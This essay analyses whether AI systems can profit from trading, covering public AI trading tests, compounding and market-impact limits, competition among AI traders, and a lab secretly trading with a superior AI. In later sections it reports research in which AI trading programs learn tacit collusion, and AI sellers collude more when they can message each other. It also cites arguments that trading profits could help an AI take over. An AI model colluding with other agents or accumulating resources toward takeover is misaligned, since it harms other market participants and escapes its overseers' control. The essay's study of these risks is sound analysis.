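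Barton and colleagues did include a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In June 2026 they replayed 416 situations from their own system and found no significant difference between Claude's decisions and those of two other models. Claude cost $204 to run, while one of the others, Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Plus, cost $8. The replay covered only seven days of short-term cryptocurrency trading, where even an excellent analyst might have little to analyze.

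Public results may also understate how well AI can trade, because anyone with a profitable system has a reason to keep it secret. According to ThinkAdvisor, Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, writes that no AI trading bot he follows has shown a lasting edge. He adds that when such strategies start working, "you will not hear about it for a while".

### How trading firms use AI

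Professional firms mostly use language models for work other than trading. According to ThinkAdvisor, quantitative funds use them to read news, hedge funds to draft memos, and banks to detect fraud, while people still supervise trades with real money. According to Sina, Chinese brokers and asset managers use language models to extract information and write reports, while separate quantitative systems and human reviewers handle the trading.

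One exception is Intelligent Alpha, which runs a fund driven by language models. It also tests how well they predict company earnings, and in the fourth quarter of 2025 ChatGPT was right about the direction of earnings estimates 68% of the time. The result is promising, but the firm has a commercial interest in it. A correct earnings forecast also does not guarantee a profit, as the traders who bought stolen earnings reports found.

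Jim Moran, who writes the investment blog Flat Circle, compared 11 public contests and found that the median model made money in only two. He argues that the same agents should do better inside a leading hedge fund, where they would have better research and cheaper trading. This is plausible, but no one has tested it publicly.

Software built for trading can do much better, as Medallion's profits show. But Medallion is exceptional, and few firms reveal how much of their profit comes from machine learning, so it is hard to tell how well these methods work for an average fund.

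Jane Street's $6 billion deal to use CoreWeave's computers shows how much a successful firm will pay for AI. The sum is about 15% of the firm's 2025 trading revenue. If we ignore other costs, the deal would pay for itself if it raised that revenue by 3% for five years. The same improvement at a firm with $40 million of revenue would pay for only $6 million of computing. A large trading business can therefore justify research that a small one cannot, even if both improve by the same percentage. Jane Street also invested in CoreWeave the same month, so it may have had reasons for the deal besides better trading.

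### Does AI help newcomers or established firms?

Hedgeweek described a disagreement in November 2026 about whether AI has made it easier for newcomers to enter the field. JPMorgan Asset Management wrote in its hedge fund outlook that AI-assisted coding and rented computing have "lowered barriers for emerging talent". A newcomer no longer needs a team of software engineers or a private data center to build a simple trading model.

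Amadeo Alentorn of Jupiter thinks data matter more than code. His team has collected data live for 20 years, so when it runs a backtest it knows what information was available on each day. The headline rule that went from a profit to a loss shows why this is an advantage. A newcomer who buys historical data today may not be able to tell when each item first became public.

Chris Taylor, a partner at a London trading firm, doubts that AI can supply the ideas either. He says language models were trained on few examples of good research on how to beat the market and "an enormous number of examples of awful alpha research". In his experience, AI tools are most useful for exploring and carrying out experienced researchers' ideas. The tools also often find patterns that greatly improve a backtest but add much less in live trading, even when researchers take strict precautions.

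Alentorn and Taylor both help run the kind of firm they say is hard to challenge, so they have an interest in persuading investors that newcomers will struggle. They also know the work far better than most outsiders. The public tests give their view some support, since cheap access to a language model has not been enough to produce a profit.

Hedgeweek also cites the large sums going to people who leave established firms. Xantium, a quantitative fund that will separate from the hedge fund firm Tudor in early 2027, expects to start with a record $9 billion. But Systematica started with $8.4 billion when it separated from BlueCrest in 2015, so investors favored experienced teams long before language models could write trading software.

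The two sides are partly talking about different things. AI has made it cheaper to build a simple trading model, but under Grossman and Stiglitz's theory, work that everyone can do cheaply should earn little. A newcomer still needs an idea that others lack, though Izydorczyk notes that beginners sometimes see things that established firms miss. A newcomer with such an idea can now test it with far fewer people, but still has to pay for good data and find the money to trade on it.

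## Would a more capable AI grow rich quickly by trading?

Most language models in public trading tests lost money. But people who expect AI to grow rich by trading have a much more capable AI in mind, so those results don't settle the question.

### The claim and its premises

Mollick, a Wharton professor, thinks a superhuman AI would make money most easily in financial markets, and he expects the first lab that builds one to hide it for as long as possible. He wrote that trading in secret "beats charging for API access" (selling customers use of the model), according to gentic.news' *Wharton Professor Argues First AGI Would Be Kept Secret* (2026).

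*The Awakening Marketplace*, an older essay on how superintelligence might first appear, similarly suggests that a superintelligence could get rich the way James Simons did, by using computers to trade. By the essay's estimate, Simons earned $1.5 billion in 2005, $1.7 billion in 2006 and $2.8 billion in 2007. His example is better evidence that an AI could grow rich by trading than that it could do so quickly, since his Medallion fund had been running for 17 years by 2005.

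*Superintelligence 8*, part of a reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, includes "economic productivity" in Bostrom's list of abilities that could help an AI take over the world, because it would bring in money. Trading is only one way to use such an ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on the dangers of AI, has also described an AI gaining power very quickly, but his scenarios rely more on new technology than on finance.

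The most specific version of the claim that a more capable AI would grow rich quickly by trading comes from an online discussion, where someone estimated that a good general AI could make 2% a day by anticipating what other traders will do.

An AI could grow rich quickly in this way only if several things are true:

- It has a large edge after costs.
- It finds many opportunities that do not all depend on the same event.
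- It or its owner has money to start with and access to a market.
- No rival has an equally good AI.
- It survives its losses.

Market access is probably by far the easiest of these conditions to meet. A lab can open a brokerage account like any other company. An AI acting alone would struggle to, because brokers check their customers' identities. However, *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency* (2025) notes that anyone with a pair of cryptographic keys can hold cryptocurrency.

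### What 2% a day would mean

Here is what happens to $10,000 that grows by 2% on each of 252 trading days a year:

| | Value at the end of the year | Profit during the year |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Year 2 | $216 million | $215 million |
| Year 3 | $32 billion | $31.5 billion |
| Year 4 | $4.7 trillion | $4.6 trillion |

The account's profit in the third year is about four fifths of Jane Street's trading revenue for 2025. By the end of the third year, the account is making more than $600 million a day, or about $160 billion a year without further growth. That is four times Jane Street's revenue and more than 20 times Medallion's average yearly profit in the 2010s.

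More than 99% of the three-year gain comes in the third year. An AI could therefore make 2% a day on $10,000 without going on to make billions.

Even a small account can grow only so fast. Aaron Brown, a former head of financial market research at AQR, explains this with the Kelly criterion in *Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning* (Brown, 2026). In his example, a portfolio beats cash by an average of 40% a year with volatility of 50%. The best leverage is 1.6x, and the fastest growth the owner can expect is about 17% in half a year.

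In general, the fastest growth rate is half the square of the Sharpe ratio. Brown's portfolio has a Sharpe ratio of 0.8, while growth of 2% a day requires a ratio of about 3.2. Some high-frequency firms have higher ratios, so 2% a day is not impossible for a small account. But at the full Kelly stake, an account growing that fast would gain or lose about 20% on a typical day and have roughly a 50% chance of losing half its starting money at some point.

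### What better forecasts could earn

The square-root law of market impact gives a rough idea of when growth would slow. Suppose an AI trades the shares of 200 large companies, each with $1 billion of shares traded daily. Each share's daily price change has a standard deviation of 2%, so the average rise or fall is about 1.6%. Every morning the AI bets the same amount on whether each share will rise or fall, without borrowing, and closes the bets a day later.

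Even if an AI correctly predicted whether each share would rise or fall every day, it would make only 1.6% a day before costs. To make 2%, it would have to borrow or know which shares were going to move most.

The next table shows what happens at different levels of accuracy if the AI reinvests its profits until it reaches the most profitable size. The table includes the full market impact of opening each bet but no other costs.

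| Bets that are right | Most profitable size | Yearly profit at that size | Time to reach it from $10,000 | Time to reach it from $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | $0.6 billion | $76 million | 33 years | Already past it |
| 60% | $2.3 billion | $610 million | 18 years | 2.3 years |
| 75% | $14 billion | $9.6 billion | 8 years | 2.2 years |
| 100% | $57 billion | $76 billion | 4.4 years | 1.5 years |

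Starting capital matters for a long time if the edge is modest. With 60% accuracy, a trader who starts with $1 billion reaches the most profitable size in a little over two years, while one who starts with $10,000 takes 18 years. At that size, either can make about $610 million a year, and more capital doesn't raise the profit. But by the time the poorer trader reaches it, the richer one has made almost $10 billion more.

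Accuracy matters even more in the long run, since going from 55% to 60% multiplies the yearly profit by eight.

An AI could earn more than these figures by trading in more markets. Medallion's predictions are much weaker than those of the AI with 75% accuracy, but it makes about as much because it trades in many more markets. But closing the bets would also move prices, which could cut the profits in the table by almost half. In the bottom row, the AI's orders are 28% of each day's trading, well beyond the range in which anyone has tested the square-root law.

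An accuracy of 75% is also extremely high. Elm's veterans were right 63% of the time with the next day's front page, and some of the traders with stolen earnings reports were right 77% of the time. To reach 75%, an AI would need information about as useful as a stolen earnings report for each of 200 companies every day.

### How predictable are prices?

Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reviews the evidence on the limits of prediction. Sotala cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who hold opposing views of expertise but agree that the future value of individual stocks is almost impossible to learn to predict, because analysts have no reliable clues to what will happen next. He also quotes the computer scientist Neil Lawrence, who argues that uncertainty builds up so fast in long forecasts that more computing power stops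 helping.

Sotala replies that a limit on prediction isn't necessarily close to current human ability. In a large forecasting tournament, the best amateurs beat intelligence analysts who had classified information. On a scale where zero is perfect and 0.5 is random guessing, these "superforecasters" scored 0.25 after the first year, compared with 0.37 for the other participants.

This is good evidence that human experts leave room for improvement, but beating a market price is harder because the price already reflects the best forecasters' opinions. Still, Kahneman and Klein's conclusion is too pessimistic about short periods. The best Taiwanese day traders could predict prices over a few hours, and Medallion has done something similar for decades, though nobody knows how much more is predictable.

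There may also be little more to win. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), the AI researcher Katja Grace distinguishes the room to play a zero-sum game better than humans from the room to win more by doing so. An AI may easily beat the human players, but it can't win more than is at stake. In trading, an AI could start by taking over the profits that skilled traders make today. To earn more than that, it would have to make other investors lose more than they already do, and they could respond by trading less.

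### Intelligence against money

Grace also doubts that intelligence generally outweighs other advantages. Money, allies and a reputation for honesty also help people get ahead, and an AI may have none of them. She cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence. The gap should be much larger if intelligence were overwhelmingly useful for getting money.

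A reader of Grace's essay replies that studies rarely measure IQs above 130, and that the largest rewards may go to a few people above that level. Trading fits this idea fairly well, since only a tiny minority of Taiwanese day traders could reliably make money. But the people who built the Medallion fund also had cheap leverage and many years to improve their models, so their fortunes did not come from intelligence alone.

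Grace also expects AI systems mostly to do work that their owners sell, with the proceeds going to those owners. If she is right, a brilliant AI trader would make a lab or a hedge fund rich without owning anything itself.

A different objection is that money will matter more than talent once AI can do most human work. At present, a rich investor can't always buy the best analysis, because brilliant analysts are rare, hard to recognize and sometimes unwilling to work for the highest bidder. But the owner of a brilliant AI can run as many copies as they can afford computers for. If two funds can both buy the same AI, the one with more money will earn more. A gifted person without money will have lost the only advantage that might have helped them catch up.

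The argument that investors can buy the best analysis is convincing if the best AI is for sale. If one lab keeps that AI to itself, other investors can't buy its analysis and may lose money to the lab. The forum post *keeping capital is the challenge* adds that a fortune will keep its value only if its owner can still get reliable information. An investor who can't tell which companies are sound could lose money very quickly to traders who can.

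*Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property* illustrates how long a large head start can last with the example of an employee who leaves a $1 trillion hedge fund and starts trading with $100 million. Even if the employee's capital grows at twice the fund's rate, catching up takes 13 years.

That figure assumes that the employee's money multiplies each year by twice as much as the fund's. If the fund grows by 10%, the employee's money has to grow by 120%. "Twice the growth rate" more naturally means 20% against 10%, and at those rates catching up would take about 106 years.

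But the employee also knows the fund's trading strategies, and according to the essay, this knowledge might be worth closer to 10% of the fund's total wealth. If the knowledge is counted as wealth, the fund is only about ten times as rich as the employee. The employee needs investors' money to use the strategies, however, and once both were competing for the same trades, the knowledge would be worth less to each.

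### One AI far ahead of the rest

Mollick's claim is strongest if one lab has a much better AI than anyone else. The lab's earnings then depend on how long its lead lasts and how much money it starts with. Suppose its AI is right 75% of the time in the example above, and rivals catch up after a year. A lab that starts with $10,000 ends the year with about $75,000, while one that starts with $1 billion makes about $3.4 billion. A short lead is therefore worth billions only to a lab that already has a lot of money or can raise it quickly.

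The lab would also find it hard to trade on a large scale without anyone noticing. Other professionals and market makers reacted even to the traders with stolen earnings news, and an AI that won almost every trade would frighten market makers much more. If the AI's profits grew too large, people might trade only when they had to, leaving it with a large share of a shrinking market. It could delay this by spreading small orders over many markets.

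A lab with the only such AI could also look for profits that current traders don't compete for. For example, it might read the accounts of every listed company, find the ones that are committing fraud, short their shares and then publish the evidence. Human short sellers already do this. Publishing the evidence means the lab doesn't have to wait years for the market to notice, but the strategy works only once for each fraud.

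Bets on distant events are a slow way to get rich even when the forecast is right. Brown and the investor Richard Dewey studied the traders who bet against American subprime mortgages between 2005 and 2008, and concluded that foreseeing the crash was the easy part. These traders paid to hold their positions for years and relied on banks that might themselves fail. Michael Burry, the most famous of them, almost lost the trade because his investors rebelled. An AI with the same forecast would also have had to pay to hold its positions, and its investors could have rebelled too.

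Making thousands of short trades avoids most of that waiting, but it doesn't protect a trader from errors in its own software. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, gives the example of an image-recognition system that labels a panda correctly and then, after a change too small for a person to see, confidently calls it a gibbon. In *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), he asks whether a tiny change in prices could likewise switch a trading system from "buy" to "strong sell". People might find it hard to tell such an error from a real insight, especially if the system is usually right for reasons they don't understand.

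### Many rivals with similar AI

If many firms have similar AI, they compete away most of the profit. Suppose ten traders know that a share priced at $100 is worth $102, and that every million shares they buy raises the price by $1. If each buys 100,000 shares, the price rises to $101 and each makes $100,000. But each could make more by buying more while the others still buy 100,000. When all ten follow this reasoning, each buys about 182,000 shares, the price rises to $101.82, and each makes only about $33,000.

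The price is now closer to the true value, which helps everyone who uses it. The traders' forecast is as good as before, but together they earn a third as much from it. In Grossman and Stiglitz's theory, the same thing happens whenever research is cheap.

Hall expects money to move towards the AI traders first. Investors prefer whoever has the best results, so if AI does better than human traders, the humans will lose their funding and leave. He saw this happen early in his career, when traders raced to react to American employment figures. It no longer makes sense for a human to try to react to them faster than a computer.

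He then expects the AI traders to crowd into the same strategies and borrow more to keep up their returns. If a strategy's edge falls from 2% a year to 0.5%, a fund that used 4x leverage to earn 8% needs 16x to earn the same return. At 16x, a 6.25% loss on its positions would wipe out its capital.

Hall became a trader in the mid-1990s, when LTCM was at its height and banks were hiring mathematicians to copy it. A senior colleague told him, half-jokingly, "The more you do, the more you make". Many clever traders using similar models made the market less stable, and Hall fears that many similar AIs would do the same.

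*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a research review, explains one reason for this. A market can set sensible prices even when individual traders are foolish, if their mistakes are unrelated and so cancel out. But AI traders that run on the same model, or learned from similar data, may all make the same mistake at once.

### Traders that learn not to compete

The ten traders would each make three times as much if they all bought fewer shares. Human traders would normally need an agreement to do this, and such an agreement is illegal and hard to enforce. If nine of them buy 100,000 shares each, the tenth can break the agreement by buying 550,000 and make about $300,000, while the others' profits fall to $55,000 each.

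Simple AI traders can learn to hold back without an agreement. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which several traders know what an asset is worth. These informed traders trade against people who buy and sell at random, investors who ignore news about the asset's value, and a market maker who sets the price. Each informed trader is a program that keeps a score for every possible action and learns which actions earn the most. The programs' only inputs are the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price, and they can't communicate.

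They still ended up with higher profits than competition would allow, and they did so in two different ways.

When there was little random trading and prices responded weakly to the asset's value, the programs learned to buy cautiously as long as the price stayed near the level that caution would produce. If it moved too far from that level, they all began to trade aggressively, which reduced profits for all of them. A program that tried to take more than its share therefore earned less later. Economists had already shown that rational companies could sustain high profits through this kind of threat.

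The threat doesn't work when there is a lot of random trading, because nobody can tell whether a rival or a random order moved the price. The programs still held back in that case, but because they had learned badly. For example, aggressive buying may be the most profitable action on average, but a program that tries it on a day when random orders cause a big loss will give it a low score and stop using it, so the low score is never corrected. A lucky gain has a less lasting effect, because the program keeps repeating the action until its score falls back to the true average. Aggressive trading has the most variable results, so the programs tend to abandon it, and they all earn more.

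Dou and his co-authors call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". Both made the market less liquid and its prices less accurate, and the extra profits came from less informed investors.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word *collusion* because to collude is to make a secret agreement and, according to the study, its traders have no agreement or intent. This distinction matters to a court deciding whether anyone broke the law, but less to an investor who pays a worse price either way.

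A bigger doubt is whether the result applies to capable AI. Dou and colleagues describe their simulations as a proof of concept. All the programs used the same simple algorithm with the same settings, and a better algorithm might not make the mistake that keeps the programs' profits high. Dou and colleagues reply that a firm would gain little by upgrading, because its rivals would upgrade too and leave everyone with minimal profits. I find this unconvincing, because a trading firm that could earn more for even a few months would probably upgrade. High-frequency firms kept buying faster connections even though the total profit available did not grow.

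The threat mechanism is more worrying because it doesn't depend on the traders being stupid. More capable traders might learn it faster or find ways to communicate. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* describes an experiment in which AI sellers in a simulated market colluded more when they could message each other, although some models colluded more readily than others. If AI traders behaved the same way, an edge shared by many firms could stay profitable for longer than the example of the ten competing traders suggests.

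### Firms with both AI and capital

Large trading firms can profit from better AI immediately. In the example of 200 shares, a $2.3 billion fund that improves its accuracy from 55% to 60% can make $610 million a year from the start, while a newcomer with the same AI and $10,000 would first need to grow its money for 18 years.

Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds expand AI research investment amid intensifying talent war*, published in October 2026, reports that quantitative funds and trading firms are already putting more money into academic research and their own AI laboratories.

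Large funds can also afford AI more easily than small rivals can. According to *AI-Driven Hedge Fund Spends $49,315 a Day On Claude* (Duprey, 2026), Situational Awareness spends $18 million a year on Claude. That is about 0.2% of the roughly $10 billion the fund had left after July. The same bill would cost a $100 million fund 18% of its capital every year.

Leverage and concentration caused most of the fund's 65% loss in the third quarter, so the loss is weak evidence about the quality of Claude's advice. But it does show that buying a lot of AI doesn't make a fund safe. Brown contrasts the fund with Citadel, which adopted its strict risk limits after its two largest funds lost about half their value in 2008. Citadel survived those losses largely because its investors couldn't withdraw their money.

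### Would investors and lenders supply the money?

Other people would invest with a newcomer who had a real edge, so the newcomer would not need to spend 18 years turning $10,000 into billions. A trader who is right 60% of the time needs about 100 independent bets to reach a t-statistic of 2. At 200 bets a day, that could take less than a day, or perhaps a few weeks if many of the bets overlap. Investors would want a longer record, but the hedge fund Situational Awareness raised billions of dollars on a fairly short one.

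Suppose investors supply the full $2.3 billion after one year and pay the AI's owner 20% of the profits. The owner, who started with almost nothing, then earns about $120 million a year. The owner gives up most of the profit but reaches full size about 17 years sooner. Starting capital therefore matters much less to a trader who can prove an edge than to one who can't.

However, investors can easily mistake luck and leverage for an edge. Brown calculates that even with the best possible leverage, a fund with his very optimistic 40% edge would make 439% in half a year less than once in a century. He therefore thinks investors should have taken Situational Awareness's return for the first half of 2026 as a warning instead of a reason to invest.

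Lenders are less reliable than long-term investors. Brown says the fund's prime brokers might have questioned its concentration but didn't while prices rose, then protected themselves when prices fell. The fund kept its Anthropic shares partly because brokers won't lend against private shares like these, so no broker could seize them. An AI that grew mainly through borrowing wouldn't have that protection.

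Raising money also makes it harder to trade in secret. A lab would have to show investors its results and tell lenders something about its positions. It could still hide its methods, as Renaissance did with Medallion. But rivals would know that someone had found a profitable strategy, and might try harder to find it too.

### Trading or selling?

A developer with a very good AI can trade with it, sell access to it, or both. Selling access produces income with less risk. Anthropic receives about $18 million a year from Situational Awareness whether the fund gains or loses. At that rate, 34 customers would pay as much as the AI with 60% accuracy could earn by trading, and about 530 would pay as much as the AI with 75% accuracy could earn. Running the model for customers costs money, so these comparisons somewhat overstate the profit from selling access. But adding a customer doesn't move prices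 against the developer, as increasing the size of a trade does.

Trading would pay better than selling the AI's work if the AI were far ahead of its rivals, the developer had billions of dollars to invest, and few customers could make good use of such a capable model. The best choice also depends on how soon rivals will catch up. Once they do, trading profits could mostly disappear. Customers would still pay for useful work, though probably at lower prices.

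Levine, the finance columnist, jokes that the standard business plan for an AI company is to build a superintelligence, ask it how to make money and then do that. The answers he suggests in *AI Can Steal Crypto Now* (2025) include internet advertising, buying up pest-control companies and stealing everyone's cryptocurrency. An AI that is better than people at most things would indeed have many ways to make money. Mollick's argument holds only if trading is the best of them, and most other businesses don't have competitors as well equipped as Jane Street.

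The leading AI labs sell access to their models, which is some evidence that current models don't provide a large trading edge. DeepSeek even lets anyone download its models, though it grew out of a Chinese quantitative hedge fund, High-Flyer, and its owners already had traders and capital. That would be a strange decision if the models were extremely profitable for trading. These choices are weaker evidence about future models, and a lab could sell one model while secretly trading with a better one.

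A developer that wants to sell forecasts and trade on them has to be careful about what it sells. If it sells its best forecasts to nine trading firms and also trades on them itself, it becomes one of the ten competing traders in the earlier example. It would make $33,000 on a trade that would have earned it $1 million alone. The other nine would have to pay it more than $967,000 in total to make up the difference, but they would make only about $298,000 between them.
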